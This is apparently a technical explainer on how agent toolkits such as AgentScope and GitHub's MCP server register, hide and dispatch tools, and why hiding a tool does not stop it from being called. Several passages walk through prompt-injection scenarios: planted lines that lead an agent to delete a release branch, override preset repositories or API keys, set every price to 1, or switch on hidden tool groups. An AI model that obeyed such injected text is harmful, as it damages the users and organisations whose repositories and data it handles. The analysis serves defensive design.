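# How LLM agent toolkits register, expose and activate tools

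## How a function becomes a tool that a model can call

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot send an email, query a database or delete a file. An LLM agent is a program that lets a model do such things. The program gives the model a list of functions, which developers call tools. When the model outputs a request for one, the program runs it and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task ends. A tool may be a few lines of code on the same machine or a service run by another company.

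Few developers write all of this code themselves. Agent toolkits keep a table of functions, describe them to the model and run the ones it calls. Many toolkits also sort tools into groups that a developer, a user or the model can switch on and off while the agent works. When a tool is switched off, the toolkit stops describing it to the model. This does not necessarily stop the program from running the tool if a call arrives anyway, and much of an agent's security depends on whether the program refuses such calls.

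### From function to schema

Take a small Python function that deletes a branch, which is a named line of work in a code repository:

```python
def delete_branch(repo: str, branch: str) -> str:
    """Delete a branch from a repository.

    Args:
        repo: The repository, written as owner/name.
        branch: The name of the branch to delete.
    """
    code_host.remove_branch(repo, branch, token=BOT_TOKEN)
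    return f"Deleted {branch} from {repo}."
```

The developer first registers the function, which means adding it to the toolkit's table of tools. *ToolRegistry* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) describes a Python library that automates most of this step. The library reads the function's signature, including the type hints that declare `repo` and `branch` as text, and the documentation underneath. It then generates a description that a model can use and stores the finished tool in a dictionary under its name. *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent framework, AgentScope, that works in much the same way. The framework also lets the developer fix some arguments in advance, such as an API key, so that the model never has to supply them.

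The generated description is the tool schema. It has a name, a description in ordinary language and a JSON Schema of the parameters. JSON is a text format for structured data, and JSON Schema is a notation for the fields that a piece of JSON must have and their types. For `delete_branch`, in the format that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, the whole schema looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_branch",
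  "description": "Delete a branch from a repository.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "repo": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The repository, written as owner/name."
      },
      "branch": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The name of the branch to delete."
      }
    },
    "required": ["repo", "branch"]
  }
}
```

The format in OpenAI's *Function calling* differs only slightly; for instance, the parameters sit under `parameters` instead of `input_schema`. Neither format has a field for the function's body or the token it uses. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude receives the schema and later the result, but never the implementation.

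Anthropic's *Define tools* ranks detailed descriptions as by far the biggest factor in how well a tool performs, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each. By that standard, the schema above needs more detail. It omits whether deleting an unmerged branch destroys work and whether the model should check with the user first.

### From schema to call

Registering a tool doesn't change the model's input. The program also has to expose the tool by placing its schema in the model's context, the text that the model processes before it generates its next output. To do this, the program attaches a list of schemas to each request. Anthropic's interface then assembles a system prompt, the block of instructions at the start of the context, from formatting rules, the schemas and the developer's own instructions. OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message, in a syntax that its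 models learned in training. The model therefore receives each tool as text near the top of the prompt. This text takes up space in the context, and OpenAI bills for it as input.

Suppose a user asks the agent to remove the old checkout branch. The model responds with a structured call:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "delete_branch",
  "input": {
    "repo": "acme/shop",
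    "branch": "old-checkout"
  }
}
```

At this point the branch still exists. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. The part of the program that acts on the call is the dispatcher, which receives the call, finds the function and runs it. A minimal dispatcher needs only a few lines:

```python
def dispatch(call):
    function = registered.get(call["name"])
    if function is None:
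        return "Unknown tool: " + call["name"]
    return function(**call["input"])
```

The sample code in OpenAI's guide has the same structure, with a case for each known function and an error for any other name. Toolkits for real deployments check more than the name. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for coding agents that validates the arguments against the tool's declared types before anything runs, so a call that lacks a branch name fails before it reaches the code host.

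The program adds the function's output, here "Deleted old-checkout from acme/shop.", to the context as a tool result with the call's identifier. It then sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's call and the result. The model can then call another tool or write its answer. With Claude, the loop continues while the response's stop reason is `tool_use`. Any other stop reason ends it, including a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal.

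Some tools run without going through the developer's dispatcher. For example, Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, in a loop that may include several searches before the developer's program gets a response. The developer chooses whether to enable such a tool, but a check in the dispatcher would run too late to stop an individual search.

Every turn resends the whole history, so providers keep a prompt cache, which stores the computation for the beginning of the prompt up to the first change since the last request. This makes repeated turns cheaper. Tool schemas sit near the start of the prompt, so changing them invalidates the cache for everything that follows. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting avoids this by keeping the list of tools the same and limiting which of them the model can call.

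### Four sets of powers

The minimal dispatcher looks up names in the table of registered tools. It never consults the list of tools that the program has exposed. If the developer drops the schema of `delete_branch` from the next request, the model no longer sees the tool, but a call with that name would still delete a branch. To prevent this the dispatcher needs a further check:

```python
    if call["name"] not in exposed:
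        return "Tool not available: " + call["name"]
```

Toolkits blur this point easily, because "disabled" can mean either thing. It helps to keep four sets apart:

- the tools that the developer has registered;
- the tools whose schemas the model can see;
- the tools that the dispatcher will run when a call arrives;
- the actions that the agent's credentials permit, credentials being the tokens and passwords that other systems accept from it.

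Exposure shapes what the model tries. The dispatcher and the credentials decide what can happen.

In this example, an agent answers questions about the repository `acme/shop`. Its developer has registered four functions and given the program one token for the code host. Because of a release freeze, the developer has configured the dispatcher to refuse merges but left the merge schema in place. Branch deletion seemed too risky to show the model, so the developer has hidden its schema but has not changed the dispatcher.

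| Action | Registered | Exposed | Dispatcher runs it | Token permits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `merge_change` | yes | yes | no | yes |
| `add_member` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `delete_branch` | yes | no | yes | yes |
| pushing a commit | no | no | no | yes |

The model can read a file. If it tries to merge a change, the dispatcher blocks it. A request to add a member to the project reaches the code host, which rejects the token. Both attempts waste a turn but do no harm. No tool pushes commits, though any other program with the token could. The `delete_branch` row is the one to worry about, because the model can't see the tool but every layer below would carry out the deletion.

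Hiding a tool makes a call to it less likely but does not rule one out. A call could still arrive through prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source enters the context and the model follows it as an instruction. A stranger might add a line to a file in the repository telling any AI assistant to call `delete_branch` on the branch `release`. When the agent reads the file to answer an innocent question, the line supplies the tool name and arguments that the hidden schema would have supplied. (Attackers can also plant such text in a tool's own description, which is called tool poisoning.) If the program exposed the tool earlier in the conversation, old calls to it may also remain in the history, where the model can see its name. And for a few common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with fixed schemas,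 so the model could plausibly write such a call without seeing a schema.

ToolRegistry has separate mechanisms for hiding a tool and for refusing a call. Ding and Stevens explain that when a developer disables a tool, it stays registered with all its metadata but is left out of the tool list and schema generation. A permission system inside the function that executes calls handles refusals. Developers label tools with tags such as `READ_ONLY`, `DESTRUCTIVE` and `PRIVILEGED`, and a policy applies the first matching rule in an ordered list to allow the call, deny it or ask a person to approve it. If `delete_branch` were tagged both destructive and privileged, a person could approve the deletion only if the rule that asks about destructive tools came before the rule that denies privileged ones.

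Similarly, in OpenHands, one component rates the risk of each tool call as low, medium, high or unknown, and another decides whether the agent must pause for the user's approval. Wang and colleagues describe the built-in rater as adding a risk field to the tool call. If the same model writes the call and fills in this field, an injected instruction that produced the call may also lower the rating, a weakness that a fixed rule based on the tool's name does not have.

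The general remedy is least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program should hold only the powers its current task needs. An agent that answers questions about code needs only read access. With a read-only token, the last column of the table would change to "no" for merging, deleting and pushing, and the code host would reject the injected deletion whatever the dispatcher did. But somebody has to know the task in advance. If the same agent is asked next week to clean up old branches, it needs a stronger token, and a token that can delete `old-checkout` may well be able to delete `release` too. The dispatcher is a better place to make such fine distinctions because it receives the arguments. ToolRegistry passes them to its permission check along with the tool's name and tags, so a developer could write a rule that protects only one branch.

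### Tools on remote servers

The function and dispatcher described so far belong to one program, but often they are in separate programs. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced an open standard, MCP, that lets servers publish tools and data to AI applications. Its use has grown quickly, and in July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

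The host is the application that runs the model and decides which schemas the model receives. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host opens a separate client connection to each MCP server, enforces security policy and user consent, and keeps the full conversation, sending each server only the context it needs.

If `delete_branch` lived on an MCP server, the host would fetch its schema with a `tools/list` request, copy the schema into the model's context and forward the model's call as a `tools/call` request. The four sets would then be split between two programs, which different organisations may well operate. The server registers and runs the function and, depending on the setup, may also hold the token for the code host. The host controls exposure and can decline to forward a call. If the host drops the schema from the context, the server would still run the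 tool for any caller it accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore requires servers to implement their own access controls, and recommends that applications always keep a person able to deny a call.

### Why toolkits group tools

Hiding a tool is weak protection, but it saves context, because each schema the model sees takes up space on every turn whether or not the model calls the tool. It also shortens the list of tools, which makes it easier for the model to choose well. Gao and colleagues give both reasons for the groups in AgentScope. OpenAI makes a soft suggestion of fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn and advises developers to measure how their own application performs with different numbers.

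A tool group is a named set of tools that a program exposes or hides together. Activating a group means switching it from hidden to exposed during a run. For example, an agent might start with the tools for reading code and activate the branch tools only when a task requires them. Tool groups were already familiar in December 2024, when *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) described "toolsets" or "toolkits" of tools with similar core functions.

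Developers can also shorten the list by merging tools. Anthropic recommends combining related operations into one tool with an `action` parameter, such as a single tool for creating, reviewing and merging proposed changes. This reduces the number of schemas and makes the choice easier for the model, but it also makes it harder to expose some operations and hide others. If one `branch` tool lists, creates and deletes branches, a switch that works on whole tools cannot hide deletion without also hiding listing. Allowing listing but blocking deletion requires a check on the arguments, either in the dispatcher or at the code host.

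## Tool groups in AgentScope

AgentScope is an agent framework from Alibaba with separate editions for Python and Java. One class, `Toolkit`, registers an agent's tools, manages their groups and runs the model's tool calls.

In the source code of an early 1.x release of AgentScope, switching off a tool group only hides its schemas from the model. The dispatcher still runs any call to the group's tools. Version 2.0, released on May 25, 2026, rebuilt the tool code and added a permission check on every tool call, according to AgentScope's *Release Notes* (2026).

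### Building a schema

Suppose that `delete_branch` took its token as a third parameter, after the repository and the branch. A developer who wants the agent to work on a single repository could register the function like this:

```python
toolkit = Toolkit()
toolkit.create_tool_group(
    group_name="branches",
    description="List, create and delete branches.",
)
toolkit.register_tool_function(
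    delete_branch,
    group_name="branches",
    preset_kwargs={"repo": "acme/shop", "token": BOT_TOKEN},
)
```

(In 1.x the function must also wrap its result in a type called `ToolResponse`.)

The toolkit first checks that the group exists and that no other tool has the same name. It then builds the schema from the signature and the docstring, the documentation text at the top of the function. Parameters without a default value are required, and those without a type hint accept any value, so omitting hints makes the schema vaguer but doesn't break the tool. The toolkit leaves `self` and `cls` out of the schema because Python fills them in when a function belongs to an object or a class. It also leaves out catch-all parameters such as `**kwargs` unless the developer asks for them. Developers can replace the description or supply a whole schema by hand.

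In the last step, the toolkit deletes the preset arguments, `repo` and `token`, from the schema's properties and its list of required fields, leaving only `branch` for the model to fill in. It stores the preset values with the registered function and adds them when a call arrives.

AgentScope's *Tool*, a tutorial for a later 1.x release, does the same with the API key of a search function. The model can't leak the key if it never enters the context, but presetting it doesn't keep it out of the tool's output. The tutorial's dummy search function returns a sentence containing both the query and the key, and a real tool that did this would put the key in the model's context.

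### What a group switch changes

A group in the early source has a name, a description, a flag for whether it is active, and optional notes on how to use its tools. The flag is false by default. `update_tool_groups` takes a list of group names and sets their flags. To select the schemas to expose, `get_json_schemas` goes through all the registered tools and returns the schemas of those whose group is active.

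Tools that a developer registers without naming a group go into a reserved group called "basic". The toolkit always returns the schemas of the tools in this group, so it behaves as if groups did not exist for a developer who never uses them. Trying to create or remove the basic group raises an error, and trying to deactivate it only logs a warning. The documentation for AgentScope 2.0.7 still describes the group as always active.

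Tools that a developer leaves in the basic group can let the model do the same things as tools in an inactive group. The tutorial puts two web-browsing tools, `navigate` and `click_element`, into an inactive group called `browser_use`, and leaves `execute_python_code` in the basic group. `navigate` is hidden from the model, but the model can still download the same page with a few lines of Python if the machine has network access.

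The toolkit returns schemas in the order they were registered. When the tutorial activates `browser_use`, the two browser schemas appear before the Python tool's schema because the sample code registered them first. The prompt cache can't be reused from the first browser schema onward. Developers who register their basic tools first keep more of the cache.

Two other methods do stop a tool from running. `remove_tool_function` deletes one function from the table of tools, and `remove_tool_groups` deletes a group along with every function in it. A later call to a removed tool returns an error. When connecting to an MCP server, the developer can name the functions to include or exclude, and the toolkit never registers the excluded ones. The drawback of removing a tool is that it has to be registered again before it can be used.

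### The meta tool before and after the change

A meta tool is a tool that changes which other tools the model can see. AgentScope's is called `reset_equipped_tools` in 1.x and `reset_tools` in 2.x. Gao and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts with web-browsing tools for research and later switches to programming tools to build something. GitHub's MCP server has a comparable meta tool, `enable_toolset`.

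Each time the toolkit collects schemas, it rebuilds the meta tool's own schema so that every group except "basic" has a true-or-false field. For an agent with a browser group and a database group, the parameters look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "browser": {
      "type": "boolean",
      "default": false,
      "description": "Open web pages and click on them."
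    },
    "database": {
      "type": "boolean",
      "default": false,
      "description": "Look up and change prices in the shop's table."
    }
  }
}
```

In the early 1.x source, the function activates the groups that the model sets to true. A value of false has no effect, so the function never deactivates a group. Yet its docstring, which the toolkit also sends to the model as the tool's description, describes a "reset" that removes the original tools first. The model therefore receives incorrect information about which tools are active. Gao and colleagues also write that an agent can activate or deactivate groups through this function.

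AgentScope's developers changed this before version 2.0. According to the description the model receives in the later tutorial, whose output dates from March 13, 2026, each call sets the final state of all groups. Under the same rule in *Meta Tool*, AgentScope's guide for version 2.0.5, any group that a call does not set to true becomes inactive, even if it was active before.

For example, an agent that manages a shop's prices might have a browser group containing `navigate` and `click_element`, and a database group containing `find_price` and `set_price`. Both groups start switched off. A user asks the agent to look up a supplier's current price for a kettle and update the shop's table.

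| Step | Fields the model sets | Active groups, early 1.x | Active groups, 2.0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the supplier's site | `browser: true` | browser | browser |
| 2. Turn to the price table | `database: true` | browser, database | database |
| 3. Go back to check whether the price includes tax | `browser: true`, `database: true` | browser, database | browser, database |
| 4. Finish with the website | `browser: false`, `database: true` | browser, database | database |
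| 5. Finish the task | none | browser, database | none |

Under the early behaviour, step 3 needs no call because the browser tools are still active. They also stay active at steps 4 and 5, when the model tries to deactivate them. An agent that works through ten groups in a long session ends up with all ten in its context, which is the problem groups were meant to solve. The developer's code can still deactivate groups with `update_tool_groups`.

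Under the later behaviour, the tool list stays short, but the model has to name every group it is keeping each time it makes a change. If it had sent only `browser: true` at step 3, it would have lost the database tools and needed another turn to get them back. Each such change also invalidates part of the prompt cache. The early function repeats the notes of every active group on each call, whereas 2.0.5 returns a group's instructions only when the group becomes active. At step 4 the database group is already active, so the model doesn't receive its instructions again.

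The later tutorial also shows that a misspelled group name can turn off active tools while the toolkit reports success. Its sample code activates `browser_use`, then calls the meta tool with a field named `browser_user`, apparently a typo. No group has that name, but the toolkit reports that 'browser_user' is now active. The call has deactivated `browser_use`, whose notes are missing when the code next prints those of all active groups. The early source also ignores unknown names and reports success, but there a typo would have left the existing groups unchanged. Rejecting unknown names with an error would fix both versions.

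### What the dispatcher checks

The 1.x dispatcher is a method called `call_tool_function`. Without its code for streaming and for handling errors, the early version amounts to this:

```python
def run(toolkit, call):
    tool = toolkit.tools.get(call["name"])
    if tool is None:
        return "No such function"
    arguments = {**tool.preset_kwargs, **call["input"]}
    return tool.original_func(**arguments)
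```

Like the minimal dispatcher shown earlier, this one runs any registered tool. It never consults the group's flag, so activation affects only exposure.

A second weakness of the line that combines the arguments is that it lets the model's arguments replace the developer's presets. The model's arguments come second in the merge, and Python keeps the later value when both dictionaries contain the same key. The dispatcher also doesn't check the call against the schema, so an argument that the schema omits goes through as long as the function accepts it.

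A developer can see both effects with one call to the `delete_branch` tool registered above:

```python
toolkit.update_tool_groups(["branches"], active=False)
await toolkit.call_tool_function(
    ToolUseBlock(
        name="delete_branch",
        input={"repo": "acme/billing", "branch": "release"},
        type="tool_use",
        id="1",
    ),
)
```

The group is off, and the developer preset the repository to `acme/shop`. In the early source code, this call still deletes the `release` branch of `acme/billing` if the token allows it.

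A model that sees only the schema has little reason to send a `repo` argument, but injected text could tell it to, just as it could supply the name of a hidden tool. Injected text could also replace the preset API key for an upload tool with an attacker's own key, and the agent might then store a company's files in the attacker's account. Some model providers can force a call to match the schema as the model generates it, which would keep the extra argument out. AgentScope's *Tool System*, a guide to version 1 of the Java edition, describes a `strict` setting that requests this from providers that support it. A check in the dispatcher would not depend on the provider.

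Python's usual tool for fixing an argument in advance, `functools.partial`, is no help here, because the toolkit takes the partial function apart and treats the fixed values as presets. A small wrapper works better:

```python
def delete_shop_branch(branch: str) -> ToolResponse:
    """Delete a branch from the shop's repository."""
    return delete_branch("acme/shop", branch, BOT_TOKEN)
```

This function has no `repo` parameter for the model to override. If the model sends one anyway, Python raises an error and the toolkit returns the error text. Version 2 of the Java edition builds a similar separation into the framework. According to AgentScope's *Tool* guide, the framework uses the model's JSON to fill in the parameters that the developer has annotated for the model. It fills in the others, such as an object that identifies the current user, from the program's own data and leaves them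 out of the schema.

### Refusing a call

In defense of the 1.x design, one could argue that groups exist to manage context and that authorization belongs in a separate layer. Later 1.x releases have such a layer. The documentation for AgentScope 1.0.21 describes middleware, which is code that wraps each tool call and can inspect or change its input and output. Middleware receives the rest of the chain as a function called `next_handler`, and the tool does not run unless the middleware calls it. The documentation lists authorization, logging and rate limits among the intended uses.

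A developer could use middleware to make group activation binding. In outline, with `text_response` standing for code that wraps a message in the right type:

```python
async def refuse_hidden_tools(kwargs, next_handler):
    name = kwargs["tool_call"]["name"]
    schemas = toolkit.get_json_schemas()
    if name not in {s["function"]["name"] for s in schemas}:
        yield text_response(f"{name} is not available.")
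        return
    async for chunk in await next_handler(**kwargs):
        yield chunk
```

The same function could discard any argument the developer preset, so the reply is correct about what 1.x can do. But the developer has to know the check is missing to write it, and the word "deactivate" suggests it is already there. By contrast, EvoFabric, an agent framework from Huawei, documents that deactivated tools "cannot be interacted with."

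In 2.x, AgentScope provides much more of this layer itself. AgentScope's *Overview* of the permission system describes three possible decisions for each tool call: run it, refuse it or ask the user. According to AgentScope's documentation for version 2.0.6, the system in default mode first checks for a rule that denies the call, then for one that requires asking the user. If neither applies, it allows calls that only read data. Other calls go through the tool's own check, and the system then compares some of them against a list of allow rules.

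According to *Tool*, AgentScope's 2.x guide to Python tools, an ordinary function that a developer wraps as a tool requires the user's approval for each call by default. A developer who writes a full tool class can also mark certain approval requests as safety checks that no allow rule can suppress. A `delete_branch` tool written this way could always require a person's consent to delete `release`, even if the user had approved deletions in general. The one exception is a bypass mode, which skips all these requests.

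None of the documented steps checks whether the tool's group is active. The guide to the meta tool describes inactive tools as hidden from the schema to free up context, and the release notes up to version 2.0.7, dated August 24, 2026, list no change that makes the toolkit refuse calls to them. The code could still contain such a check, which a developer can test for by deactivating a group and calling one of its tools. Without that test, it is safer to assume that 2.x also leaves hidden tools callable.

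If the model calls a hidden tool, the permission system limits the damage. A stray call to a wrapped `delete_branch` would prompt the user, who can refuse it. But the default mode allows read-only calls without asking, so an attacker could use a hidden tool that reads customer records to leak them. A developer could add a deny rule for that tool. The middleware hook `on_check_permission`, available since version 2.0.6, can also replace the system's decision on a call and would be a natural place to check whether the tool is active.

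The 2.x guide lists no option for preset arguments among the settings for wrapped functions, so the merging problem has no direct counterpart there. A developer can keep the token inside a tool class or use a wrapper like the one above.

### When the agent chooses its own groups

Besides the saving in context, Gao and colleagues point to a "paradox of choice", citing studies in which agents with too many tools chose the wrong one or filled in its parameters incorrectly. They argue for grouping tools because people use them in clusters. Automating a website, for instance, usually means opening a page, clicking and typing, so it makes sense to show or hide those tools together.

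The AgentScope paper concludes that groups significantly reduce the search space and thereby make an agent more efficient and reliable. Groups do reduce the search space, since the model has fewer tools to choose from at once. But the paper offers no measurement of its own alongside the claim about efficiency and reliability, such as a comparison of the same agent with and without groups. A meta tool also adds a decision that can go wrong, because the model has to choose a group from its name and a short description, without seeing the tools inside. If it picks badly, it may conclude that it can't do the task, or it may find a clumsier way to work around the missing tool. A fair test would count those failures against the gains from a shorter list.

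The security problem is harder to fix, because the model that reads untrusted text also decides which tool groups are active. Suppose the supplier's page in the earlier run contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to set every price to 1. Even under the overwriting rule, where the browser tools disappear at step 2, the page's text stays in the conversation, and the model can now call `set_price`. If the database group was inactive when the model read the page, the hidden text could include an instruction to activate it first. The middleware shown above would not block the later `set_price` call, because the tool would be visible by then.

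For this reason, groups that the agent can switch on are a poor way to enforce user permissions. Yet AgentScope's guide to version 1 of the Java edition lists "Permission control" as a use for groups, with different tools for different user roles, and its sample code creates an inactive group called `admin`. That works only if the dispatcher refuses calls to inactive tools, which the guide never states, and if the model has no meta tool to activate `admin` itself. In 1.x, developers had to enable the meta tool explicitly. The 2.0.5 toolkit for Python adds it automatically once any group besides "basic" exists, so a developer who creates an `admin` group there also lets the model activate it.

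The model activates a tool group through an ordinary call to the meta tool, so middleware or a deny rule can block it. In version 2 of the Java edition, a developer can also tie a tool group to a skill, which is a folder of written instructions for a particular job. Reading the skill's instructions activates the group without a call to the meta tool, so this route must be blocked too. It is simpler to build a separate toolkit for each kind of user and include the administrator's functions only in the administrator's toolkit. The dispatcher then cannot run those functions for other users, whichever groups the model activates.

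## Toolsets in GitHub's MCP server

GitHub hosts code repositories and related work, such as issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes). Its MCP server lets agents read and change all of this. GitHub runs a remote copy of the server that any compatible host can use, and because the server is open source, developers can also run it on their own machines.

GitHub sorts the server's roughly 90 tools into groups called toolsets. The server filters the full collection, called the inventory, and registers only the remaining tools with the component that answers MCP requests. That component lists and runs tools from the same table, so switching a toolset off also stops its tools from running. In AgentScope 1.x, by contrast, the dispatcher could run tools that the model's list left out.

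*Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026), from the Japanese IT company Classmethod, tests whether a hidden tool can still be called. The author ran a local copy of the server in read-only mode, which removes every tool that can make changes, and sent a call to `create_repository` directly, without a model. The server replied that the tool was unknown. A prompt injection that named a hidden tool would get the same reply. The test covered one tool in one mode, but toolset selection uses the same filter, so a call to a tool in a disabled toolset should also fail.

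### Letting the model enable toolsets

In April 2025 the server had six toolsets, all on by default: `repos`, `issues`, `users`, `pull_requests`, `code_security` and `experiments`. Developers could pass a shorter list at startup. That month GitHub also released an optional mode, `--dynamic-toolsets`, in which an agent started with only four tools and the model picked toolsets as it worked. The maintainer SamMorrowDrums explained in *Feedback for dynamic tool selection* (2025) that too many tools confused models and that GitHub had many more to add.

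Three of the tools were meta tools. `list_available_toolsets` returned every toolset's name, description and whether it was on. `get_toolset_tools` returned the names and descriptions of the tools in one toolset, and `enable_toolset` switched a toolset on. If a user asked for the issues assigned to them, the model could list the toolsets, get the tools in `issues`, enable that toolset and then search.

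`get_toolset_tools` let the model check which tools it would get before enabling them, unlike AgentScope's meta tool, but the check took an extra turn. None of the three tools could disable a toolset, so the tool list could only grow during a run, as in early AgentScope.

In GitHub's later code for `enable_toolset`, translated here from Go into simplified Python, the steps are:

```python
def enable_toolset(name):
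    if not inventory.has_toolset(name):
        return f"Toolset {name} not found"
    if inventory.is_enabled(name):
        return f"Toolset {name} is already enabled"
    inventory.enable(name)
    tools = inventory.tools_for_toolset(name)
    for tool in tools:
        server.register(tool)
    return f"Toolset {name} enabled with {len(tools)} tools"
```

A misspelled name produces an error here, and the tool's schema also lists the valid names. The server rejects any call to the toolset's tools until the loop has run, then accepts them. The model could therefore change which tools the dispatcher would run, as well as which tools the model itself could see.

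According to a code comment in the 2025 version of GitHub's server, enabling a toolset affects the tools of every connected client. This hardly matters for a local server used by only one host. But on a shared server, an agent that read a malicious issue in one conversation could have added tools to another person's conversation.

### A read-only label on `enable_toolset`

An MCP server can declare that a tool changes nothing by setting the tool's `readOnlyHint` field to true. A host may use this hint to decide when to ask the user for approval. GitHub set the field to true for `enable_toolset`, with this explanation in a comment in the 2025 code: "Not modifying GitHub data so no need to show a warning".

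The comment is correct about the data, since enabling a toolset doesn't change any repository. But the call gives the agent access to more tools, and a host that runs read-only tools without approval would not alert the user. If an injected instruction led the agent to enable `pull_requests` and then call `merge_pull_request`, the host would still ask before merging, because the merge tool is labeled as a write tool. Read-only tools would not prompt that check. For example, an injected instruction could lead the agent to enable `code_security` and read alerts about weaknesses in a repository's code without any approval request.

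Setting the hint to false would have let such a host ask the user once per toolset. This would have meant more interruptions in a mode designed to let the agent find its own tools, but they seem justified because the user would be deciding whether to expand the agent's powers.

GitHub's server uses the same field for its read-only mode, which drops every tool whose hint is not true. The model could not use `enable_toolset` to get around this. According to GitHub's package documentation on pkg.go.dev, the function that collects a toolset's tools ignores whether the toolset is on but "still respects the read-only filter". Enabling `issues` in read-only mode would therefore add the tools for reading issues but not those for creating or editing them. The 2025 package also had a read-only setting and kept each toolset's read and write tools separate.

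The documentation mentions no other filter that this function applies. Later versions let operators exclude individual tools by name, and those who combined exclusions with the dynamic mode had good reason to check whether `enable_toolset` re-enabled an excluded tool.

### Shorter lists

Most users never turned on the dynamic mode, so they got every toolset by default. The maintainer tonytrg wrote in an announcement, *Improving GitHub MCP Server Performance and Resource Consumption*, that this default caused problems for most users. GitHub studied which tools people used and, in October 2025, reduced the default to five toolsets: `context` (information about the current user and teams), `repos`, `issues`, `pull_requests` and `users`. The toolsets that became optional include notifications, gists, security alerts and GitHub Actions, the service that runs a repository's automated tests and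 deployments.

GitHub made this change to save resources and help models choose tools, but it also reduced what an attacker could do through an agent. With the default settings, text injected in an issue could no longer make the agent start a deployment with the Actions tools. It could still lead the agent to try to change files, because `repos` was one of the five default toolsets.

Until December 2025, users could enable only whole toolsets, so someone who needed just `get_file_contents` and `pull_request_read` had to enable two toolsets with 27 tools in total. GitHub then let users select individual tools, with a `--tools` option for the local server and an `X-MCP-Tools` header for the remote one. GitHub found that loading three to ten of the most-used tools took about 60 to 90% less context than loading the five default toolsets. The range is wide because schemas differ in length and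 users need different numbers of tools. The announcement does not include task completion rates.

Choosing individual tools is harder than choosing toolsets, because the user has to predict each tool the agent will need. A misspelled tool name prevents the server from starting, which is inconvenient but safer than ignoring the mistake, as AgentScope did with misspelled group names.

### Hiding tools by token scope

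When GitHub launched the dynamic mode, a user asked whether the server could also hide tools the user's token did not permit. GitHub added this filtering in January 2026 for classic personal access tokens, the older of its two kinds of token for individual users. A classic token carries scopes, broad named permissions such as `gist` or `notifications`.

At startup the server sends GitHub's API a small request and reads the token's scopes from the reply. It then hides the tools that need other scopes. With a token that has only `repo` and `gist`, for example, the model does not see tools for managing an organization or reading notifications. The treatment of other tokens differs, as GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering* sets out:

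| Authentication | Tools shown, among those enabled | If the permission is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token (`ghp_`) | Those that the token's scopes allow | The server hides the tool |
| Fine-grained personal access token (`github_pat_`) | All | GitHub's API refuses the call |
| OAuth login, on the remote server | All | The host asks the user to grant the scope |
| GitHub App token (`ghs_`) | All | The API refuses, based on the app's permissions |
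| Other server-to-server tokens | All | The API refuses, based on the app's or token's settings |

OAuth is a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access to an account without giving it the password.

The one exception for classic tokens is that tools that only read repositories stay visible without the `repo` scope, because they also work on public repositories. If the server cannot find out the token's scopes, for example because of a network fault, it logs a warning and shows all the tools.

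Showing every tool after a failed scope lookup poses little security risk because the API checks the token on every call, whether or not the server has hidden the tool. The extra tools take up some context and may lead to a few rejected calls, but they don't give the agent any new power. For the same reason, scope filtering adds almost no protection beyond what the token already provides. Its main benefit is a shorter list with fewer tools that are bound to fail.

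Classic scopes are also too broad to separate reading from writing. GitHub (2026) lists `repo` as the required scope both for viewing the results of automated jobs and for starting or cancelling them. A fine-grained token is better for least privilege because it can limit an agent to particular repositories and permissions. But GitHub's API does not report these permissions in the header that the server reads, so the model's tool list includes tools it cannot use. An operator who wants both a narrow token and a short tool list has to choose the tools by hand.

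With an OAuth login, the agent can gain new capabilities during a run, as it could with `enable_toolset`, but the user has to approve each new scope. An approved scope covers more than the call that prompted the request. For example, a user who grants `repo` so that an agent can create one issue also authorizes tools that edit files, if the operator has enabled them.

### Read-only mode comes first

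Operators can combine toolsets, individual tools, exclusions and read-only mode. The rules for combining them, leaving out a few features such as experimental tools, amount to this:

```python
def is_available(tool, config):
    if config.read_only and not tool.read_only_hint:
        return False
    if tool.name in config.excluded_tools:
        return False
    if not config.token_allows(tool):
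        return False
    return (tool.toolset in config.toolsets
            or tool.name in config.tools)
```

A tool needs to pass only one of the two tests on the last line, so individually named tools are added to those from the enabled toolsets. The earlier checks can only remove tools. If an operator names `create_pull_request` in `--tools` and also sets `--read-only`, the server leaves the tool out. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* calls read-only mode a "strict security filter" that overrides every other setting.

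Such a filter works only if every way of starting the server applies it. In early 2026 GitHub added a way to run the program as an HTTP server, so that a company could share one copy among its staff. The new mode ignored `--read-only`, `--toolsets` and the other startup options, so any request could reach any tool. An administrator might have set up a read-only server without knowing that it accepted writes. In March 2026 the maintainer SamMorrowDrums proposed a fix in *feat(http): enforce static CLI flags as upper bound for per-request filtering*. The server now builds a list of allowed tools once, from its startup options, and each request can narrow the list but not extend it. If the administrator sets no options, requests can still use any tool.

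The server supplies forms that some hosts can display for writing issues and pull requests. Read-only mode removed the write tools but still listed these forms. In June 2026 the contributor he-yufeng (2026) submitted a change to hide them too.

Read-only mode also depends on GitHub labelling each tool correctly, as the Classmethod test points out. If a developer marked a write tool as read-only by mistake, the filter would let it through. The test recommends pairing the mode with a fine-grained token. If that token lacks write permission, GitHub's API refuses writes even when the filter fails, as it did over HTTP.

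### The end of run-time activation

On May 20, 2026, GitHub deleted the three meta tools and the `--dynamic-toolsets` option. In current versions, the configuration determines which toolsets are enabled, and the model cannot change the selection.

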